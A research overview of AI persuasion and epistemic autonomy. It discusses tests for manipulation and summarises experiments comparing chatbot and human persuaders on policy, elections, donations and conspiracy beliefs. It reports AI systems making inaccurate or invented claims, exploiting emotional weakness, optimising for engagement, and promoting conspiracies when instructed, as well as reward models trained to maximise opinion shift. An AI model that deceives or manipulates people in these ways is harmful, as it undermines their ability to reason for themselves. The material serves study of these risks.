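# AI Persuasion, Addictive Content and People's Ability to Form Their Own Beliefs

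## What it means to form your own beliefs, and how influence can interfere

AI persuasion occurs when AI systems change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to produce text. The feeds that choose videos and posts for people raise many of the same problems. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, whether or not anyone meant it to. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check a language model called LaMDA for discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, which Google had not intended.

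Changing people's minds is not harmful in itself. Teachers and doctors do it daily, and people pay fitness coaches to do it. But some influence may damage a person's ability to work out what to believe, and judging whether it does requires knowing what that ability is.

### Thinking for oneself, with others

Philosophers call forming your own beliefs epistemic autonomy. It leaves room for influence, which nobody can escape or should want to. As Levy (2023) points out in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, most of what anyone knows comes from the word of others, including what happened long ago, what is happening in their own country, and whether a lump is dangerous. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson imagines a Maverick who takes nobody's word for anything and so ends up with very few beliefs, many of them wrong. The Codependent, by contrast, defers to others on nearly every question,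 including whom to defer to. People who manage their intellectual lives well judge when to rely on their own thinking and when to rely on someone else's, and they do it because they care about the truth.

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own thinking, including the thinking they do with others. Levy and Matheson agree on the substance, but Levy would drop the word "autonomy" and speak of interdependence because, Levy argues, the old name lends respectability to calls to "do your own research". The complaint is fair. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot produced a good argument has still exercised the ability described here. Whether influence interferes with that ability therefore depends on how the influence works.

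### Persuasion and manipulation

In the broad sense, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) includes both rational persuasion and manipulation under the term. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) limits it to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. This report uses the broad sense because an experiment can measure whether people changed their minds without showing how. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect and reject.

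Honest persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in a real conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm by subverting a person's reasoning, even when it fails to persuade them. Outcome harm occurs only if the person ends up with a belief or a choice that is bad for them. Honest argument can also lead to outcome harm, as when a parent is persuaded to serve a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so counting changed minds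 is a poor way to measure manipulation.

### Four tests on one case

Suppose a woman has decided against a heart operation her surgeon recommends. She talks it over with a chatbot, which urges her to change her mind. Philosophers have offered several tests for when such urging is manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects counterexamples to most of them.

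**Deception.** The chatbot clearly deceives its listener if it cites a clinical trial that never took place. Many philosophers also count it as deception to cause other faulty states of mind, such as a fear out of proportion to the risk. But the chatbot might use selected evidence, which means true facts chosen to move the listener in one direction. For example, it might mention the survival figures and the patients who did well but leave out the months of recovery. Whether this deceives her depends a good deal on what she takes the chatbot to be. If she believes it is an impartial adviser, she will not discount what it tells her as she would if a salesman gave her the same facts.

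**Bypassing reason.** On one test, influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's reason. A chatbot could tell a patient considering an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive it, or that 10 per cent die. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first version, although both report the same fact. Defenders of such "nudges" reply that the fact has to be phrased somehow. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway car who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out through the closing doors. He is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. The test has trouble with other cases, however. Most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they hide nothing from the person's conscious mind. A vivid account of a heart attack works on the patient's feelings, but may still help her see what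 is at stake.

**Exploiting weakness.** Now the chatbot returns to the subject late at night, after she has written that she is frightened and alone, or it produces messages about how hurt it will be if she refuses. In 1986, the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King described a human version, in which a patient takes a drug mainly because the physician will be upset otherwise. This test applies even when the pressure is open, but it is hard to say what counts as a weakness. An appeal to her grandchildren plays on her attachment to them, which is also a good reason to want to live.

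**Endorsement.** Influence passes this test if she would still stand by the way she changed her mind after learning everything about it, including the instructions the chatbot ran on, what it left out, and why it raised the matter at that hour. She might not mind the 90 per cent but be furious about the late-night messages. The test is attractive in that it leaves the standard to her, but this is also its flaw, because influence that reshapes the standards by which a person judges influence will always pass. Matheson borrows the case of Harriet from the philosopher Oshana. Harriet is a subservient wife who is content with her subservience because the people around her have taught her that she is inferior to her husband, and she endorses the influence that made her this way. Gratitude also distorts the test, since a patient who recovers may forgive anything.

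The invented trial fails all four tests, and a balanced summary of the evidence passes them. The selected facts and the framing fall in between, which is a problem because a fluent chatbot can produce both without limit. Some philosophers conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation. In practice, the endorsement test is probably the most useful, as long as the person judges by standards that didn't come from the influence itself.

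### Intent, and what a training signal does to it

It also makes sense to ask what a human adviser was trying to do, but that question is misleading for a chatbot because its answers depend partly on what its training rewarded. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. People then rate or compare its answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards raters' approval, which overlaps with accuracy and usefulness but is not the same as either. Developers can also train reward models to predict other things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict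 how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-source models they tried by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. For example, a video service's software that is rewarded for watch time may learn to steer people into very long series, because viewers who have already watched hours of one tend to continue. The software has a clear incentive to do this, but it is possible that neither the software nor its designers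 intend it.

If manipulation requires intent, the video service manipulates nobody, although a human programmer who chose the same schedule for the same reason plainly would. Without that requirement, a system producing random outputs could manipulate people by accident. Philosophers have proposed intermediate positions. Some speak of "manipulation-like" influence. Others locate the fault in a disregard for whether the influence gives people reasons, or in a designer's lack of care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), on the European Union's AI law, lists the designers, the product's purpose, the user and the foreseeable effects as sources from which a court might impute intent. Foreseeability looks the most workable of these, because it resembles ordinary negligence and does not require establishing what a machine intended. If a chatbot's training has favoured messages that keep frightened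 people talking, the effect on the heart patient is the same whether or not anyone planned it.

### Three routes

The most studied form of AI influence is argument in a conversation, where a chatbot offers facts and reasons on a question and the user's opinion changes before the conversation ends.

**Products that people find hard to leave** can influence them without arguing for anything. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built at Microsoft, whose designers optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. By the company's own figures, it averaged 23, compared with nine in text conversations between humans. Such a product first changes how people spend their time, and through that, whom else they hear from.

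The remaining route is **trust in a habitual adviser**. No one has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the expertise of others. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect people to rely increasingly on AI systems for this expertise. An adviser that someone consults every day hardly has to give reasons. The person accepts its answer and may stop forming a judgement at all, a habit called belief offloading.

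Different kinds of influence can work together. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that paid for the mention. These kinds of influence also do different damage. A misleading argument corrupts one belief but leaves the person able to correct it later, whereas long reliance can weaken that ability.

### How researchers measure a shift in attitude

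Argument is the easiest route to study in an experiment. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then assign them at random to a persuasive conversation (the treatment group) or to something else (the control group). Afterwards they ask again. Suppose the results are these:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 40 | 54 |
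| Control | 40 | 43 |

The treatment group's average rose by 14 points, but the conversation did not cause all of that rise. The control group's average rose by three points with no persuasion, perhaps because being asked made people think. Because assignment was random, the treatment group would also have ended up near 43 without the conversation. The attitude shift is the difference between the two final averages, 54 − 43 = 11 percentage points.

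An 11-point shift is an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or a quarter of them by 44 and the rest not at all. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

When comparing studies, it also matters what the control group did and when the researchers measured the shift. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the shift reflects the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. In the Gemini study, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the shift is only what talking to the model added to the effect of the cards. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again after five to ten months, an average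 shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### Super-persuasion

In the same experiments, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Clark (2026) reported the result in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, under the heading "Superpersuasion". That term is better reserved for persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best humans in important settings, not only in short experiments. Text chats of about 15 minutes with paid volunteers do not meet that standard, even if the AI is far more persuasive than the humans.

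Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, divides persuasive ability into four levels: the median human, the median professional, the peak human (such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy) and superhuman. Linch places current AI systems between the median human and the median professional. This estimate covers all kinds of persuasion, including mass movements and long relationships, and Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen in the real world than to the experiments. The estimate is one writer's judgement, and Linch calls the tiers crude.

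The top of the ladder is hard to picture, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. This raises a problem for the endorsement test, because the child might well approve of how the adult did it.

Unfiltered exposure to influence that strong may distort people's beliefs in ways they cannot detect. But AI also makes it easy to withdraw. In a scenario by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, communities retreat into enclaves whose filters and media block all corrections along with the manipulation.

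## How a conversation with an AI changes someone's mind

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from short typed conversations, usually about politics and usually with paid volunteers. For their 2026 comparison of AI systems with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 of these conversations from 6,923 people. Typically, a volunteer on Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, first rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. The study's website then connected them to a partner without revealing whether it was a person or a machine. If the partner was an AI, it had been instructed to argue for one side using facts and evidence. It answered each message in under a second with nearly 300 words, including about six claims that could be fact-checked. After about six rounds, which took around 14 minutes, the volunteer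 rated the proposal again.

Rating a belief only before and after a conversation shows whether it changed, but not when. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people for a new rating after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. They sorted the ratings of 84 people into two patterns. In the first, 44 people hardly moved and ended about 4 points closer to the AI's side. In the second, 40 people moved a long way in the first exchanges, slipped part of the way back and then settled about 44 points from where they had started. The split may be less clean than it looks, because the sample is small and the researchers choose how many groups the sorting method produces.

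The back-and-forth of a conversation may add little to its persuasive effect. In their earlier study of 19 language models, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o and others talk to the same model. Reading moved people by 6.1 points, and talking moved them by 2.9 points more. With the later GPT-4.5, reading moved them by 6.9 points and talking by 3.6 more. But a conversation has room for far more than 200 words, so the extra effect may come mostly from the amount of material. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages which drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

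### Five groups of human persuaders

In the 2026 experiments, versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok competed against five groups of people. The figures below are attitude shifts in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their attitude shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
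| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific workers. To find gifted laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed over 9,475 conversations, and invited back roughly the top tenth. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition.

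The debaters also had advantages that persuaders seldom get. They voted for the ten policy positions they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best of them could win £1,000, and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation that was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

To check whether any individual was more persuasive than the AI, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below that average. The AI also changed more people from opponents to supporters. Among those who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human groups.

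The format favored the AI in some respects. Everyone typed, nobody could paste in a prepared passage, and the human persuaders could not start writing while their partner was still composing a message. All the pairs were strangers, so no debater had the trust that a friend or a family doctor starts with. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part, and they may well do better. These are reasons to doubt that the AI would have the same lead in person, but they are weaker reasons to doubt it in text, where political campaigns already send billions of messages each election cycle.

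### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

If the debaters lost because they did not know what worked, they should have improved once they could study the AI that beat them. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written in their place at any point in their own conversations. They could also see how much each of those conversations had changed the other person's views.

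They did pick up its habits. Their messages grew 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, a change small enough to be chance. On the statistical model that the researchers used for this comparison, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead of 4.6 in the table comes from a different model, which also includes the canvassers' conversations.)

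The gap closed only when the researchers handicapped the AI. Elite debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. Delaying the AI's replies was easy. Shortening them was harder, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target length every day:

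target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through its conversations. Its target for the remaining half is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words, which would bring its final average to 54.

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People stayed for 6.4 rounds on average, close to the 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, but the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

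People also rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower than the fast one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and they found the slowed AI more human. If warmth or rapport had been the main reason the AI persuaded people, one would expect those ratings to fall furthest.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying a lot of information quickly. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in attitude shift. The pattern also held among the humans alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. In 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuader relied more on stories,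 shared values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

This is good evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of information. The restricted AI sent shorter messages with fewer facts, and sent them more slowly. Any of these differences could have made it less persuasive. For example, quick, long replies may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

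Counting claims also doesn't explain why they persuade. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the claims are. The first two possibilities are close to ordinary reasoning. The third comes closer to bypassing it, and a person who learned that they had been swayed by the number of claims alone might not stand by their new view.

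### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues examined the same question by varying the models' size, training, instructions and information about the listener. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to xAI's Grok 3. The study involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political positions. Participants needed to stay for only two rounds to collect the fee, but they talked for seven rounds and nine minutes on average.

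| What the researchers compared | Change in attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in a model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size (August 2024 and March 2025) | +3.5 |
| Open-source models with and without a reward model trained on persuasion | +2.3 |
| Commercial models with and without such a reward model | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
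| Personal information about the listener, against none | +0.4 |

A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than one might expect. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Those versions had different post-training, the stages that come after a model learns to predict text. Among commercial models, whose post-training varies a great deal, the researchers found no reliable effect of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

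Training for persuasion can also make a small model as persuasive as a larger one. Using the reward model described earlier to choose replies raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download the Llama model, so a group that wants a persuasive chatbot does not need a leading company's model or its permission.

It is less clear which kind of training works. When the researchers trained open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, the models did not become measurably more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a study of 835 Americans who read written arguments. After a small model was trained on persuasive texts, its arguments changed attitudes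 by 0.30 standard deviations more than before, a small effect. Training it further to prefer winning arguments to losing ones added nothing. The two studies are hard to compare because the first tested live conversation and the second tested fixed texts. Choosing the best of a dozen replies to a particular person also differs from training a model on old preferences.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions, and this one moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Other instructions told the model to tell stories, to recast its case in terms of the listener's moral values, or to practise deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader asks about people's experiences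 and listens without judging. Moral recasting and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

The claims became less accurate as they grew more numerous. The researchers checked 466,769 of them with a model that could search the web, after confirming on a sample that its scores largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims met that standard, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

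The researchers estimate that combining the most effective settings would shift people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Conversations across the experiments averaged between five and six checkable claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate.

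When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. More likely, a model told to give more facts starts to run out of good ones and makes false claims instead.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

People may be easier to persuade on policy questions than in elections, where they already have a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It also included an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the election experiments, people were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates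 in a conversation of three to five rounds.

The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. In its best-known result, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The Canadian and Polish experiments also found that chatbots changed people's preferences. Overall, the effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

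A shift of 3.9 points is small compared with the eight to ten points common on policy questions, and prior knowledge may explain the difference. Experiments on human persuasion have found that voters respond more to information about candidates they know less about, and by late 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, because the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

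Facts about policy again worked better than arguments about a candidate's character. The chatbots' claims were again sometimes inaccurate, and according to Nature Asia (2025), chatbots that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion may spread errors unequally even when the AI is told to be truthful. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but voters who encounter such a chatbot outside a study might not.

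*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with advertisements within the same experiment. Comparing them across separate experiments is risky, because the participants and the questions differ. The paper's first experiment, at Yale in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, and others discussed the question with one of four chatbots.

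The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These changes are not comparable with attitude shifts on the 100-point scale. For a second question, on the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples. By that estimate, the video moved 5.9 per cent of people and the chatbots moved 13.6 per cent.

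The advantage seems to be recent, as an earlier comparison with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human material. It is also an advantage per person reached, not per minute of attention. A typical participant exchanged seven rounds of messages with the chatbot, which wrote 614 words, and this takes longer than watching a one-minute video. A campaign manager would also have to consider how many voters would finish the conversation and how many would finish the video.

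Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, though the range on immigration was only 18.8 to 22.4 points. In a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the same two companies' models ranked first and last.

One of the Yale results also fits poorly with the information-supply explanation. The researchers reused the exact instruction that had done best in the 19-model study, which told models to rely on facts. Averaged over all four models, it made no difference. Claude, Gemini and Grok made slight gains, too small to mean much, but GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive, with the share of people persuaded falling from 17.1 per cent to 12.7. Telling a model to use facts evidently doesn't ensure that it supplies them persuasively, and its response to the instruction depends on its training.

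### Personal data as a rival explanation

Many people worry more about an AI that knows a lot about them than about one that knows a lot of facts. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this concern. In the study, 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

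Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human debaters. When it had them, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties (1.812 / 2.812). The same facts did not make human debaters more persuasive, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to absorb and use them.

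This seems to contradict the 19-model study, where personal information added less than half a point. One reason for the difference is that the debate study's estimate is less precise. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates with the personalised GPT-4, and the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. The 19-model study had tens of thousands of participants. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the messages: they gave models a person's initial rating and written reasons, trained them on conversations labelled with personal details, and built a reward model that used those details to choose replies. No method added more than a point in any experiment. The researchers infer that people differ less than one might suppose in what persuades them, so tailoring can add little.

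The design of the debates may matter as much. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more than it did, so GPT-4 could not win by saying more. Choosing the right argument for a particular person may matter a lot when a reply is that short, whereas a 300-word reply can include that argument along with five others. This fits the researchers' suspicion that GPT-4 used the personal facts to choose which issues to raise, while its style hardly changed. No one has tested the idea directly, which would take an experiment that varies both the length of replies and the use of personal data.

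Other results are mixed, but on balance they suggest that personalisation alone does not make AI much more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI debater that used only personal information did worse than a simple written argument, while one that combined personal information with statistics, some of them invented, did better than debaters that used only one of the two. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, every AI-written text used the reader's profile, and those by GPT-4 persuaded people no more than a neutral text did.

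The more favourable evidence on tailored messages tends to rest on people's opinions of them. In one part of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written political messages higher when they matched their ideology, and said they would donate about $2 more out of $100 to the politician who used them. But a person can rate a message as persuasive because it agrees with what they already think, even if it hasn't changed their mind.

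Present evidence suggests that these chatbots persuade people more by supplying information than by personalising their arguments. This conclusion covers only the kinds of personal data researchers have tried, mostly demographic facts and a paragraph or so of stated opinion. An assistant that had read someone's messages for two years would have far more information to use in tailoring its arguments.

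### From opinions to money

People can change a rating without committing to anything, so a change of opinion is weak evidence that they would act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by the same research group, reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which an AI urged them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to give money to the organisation behind it. The AI got people to act, but its effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated. Conversations dense with information, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

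In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues changed the AI's instructions, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to explain in concrete terms what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

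The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on a neutral topic, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more each. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better at making its case than the canvassers. Because it was rated higher on everything, the ratings are little help in working out which quality made it more persuasive.

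The sums were tiny. Participants could give away at most £1, which the researchers had just handed them. Giving away 21 pence more of a windfall is very different from setting up a monthly payment, and even more different from changing a vote. The canvassers also had to work by typing. The experiment does show that the AI's lead extends beyond answers on a rating scale, because a participant who only wanted to please the researchers could have agreed with everything and kept the pound. Whether the lead would hold when people have something to lose is still unknown.

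### How much lasts

Moore and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues and the Yale team measured opinions only at the end of the session, so their experiments cannot show how much of the effects remained a month later.

Two studies measured people's views again after about a month. In the 19-model study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. At that rate, a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Separate experiments on conspiracy beliefs have followed people for two months.

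The 2026 study has no one-month figure. After five to ten months, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, or 14 per cent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5 per cent of its original size, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. The effect on generosity was also undetectable when participants were offered a new £1 about four and a half months after the original experiment. Those who had talked to the AI gave no detectably larger share of it than the others.

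The small effect that remained after ten months suggests that people hadn't simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to give a similar answer so much later. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, which counts against the suspicion that the AI merely overwhelms its listeners. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so the AI's effect should have faded faster if people had given in to a flood of claims without weighing them.

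All of these figures measure the effect that remains after one conversation, or at most a few. People who use a chatbot every day may return to the same subject many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain a shift or add to it.

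## Whether truth protects the listener

If chatbots persuade people mainly by supplying information, they should be better at arguing for true conclusions than for false ones, because true conclusions have more evidence behind them. A chatbot defending a false conclusion has to use weak evidence or invent some, and listeners might notice. Early experiments on conspiracy theories were consistent with this prediction, but later experiments have given it much less support.

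### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group instead talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

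Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the believers who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect had barely shrunk two months later, whereas the shifts on political questions shrank by more than half within a month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

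In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time to find out why this worked. The effect persisted when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument. Roughly halving the length of the replies made little difference, which counts against the view that the quantity of information persuades people. Someone who believes a theory for specific reasons may need an answer to those reasons more than a long list of facts.

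In these experiments, however, the AI nearly always argued for the truth. The 2024 paper left open whether it would do as well arguing for something false.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required accurate and truthful arguments in the other.

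The table gives the average change in belief from before to after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found that people who chat with an AI about something unrelated hardly change their beliefs.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
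| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the difference in persuasiveness between arguing for the theories and arguing against them was small enough to be chance. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok were slightly better at arguing for them. But very large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

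A higher proportion of false claims did not reliably make a model more persuasive either. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though its proportion of false claims was less than half of Gemini's.

People also didn't seem to sense that something was wrong. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. A pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the changes in belief.

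These participants began undecided, which makes the two directions easy to compare, but the experiments cannot show whether an AI could convince a firm sceptic that the moon landings were faked.

### What an accuracy rule does

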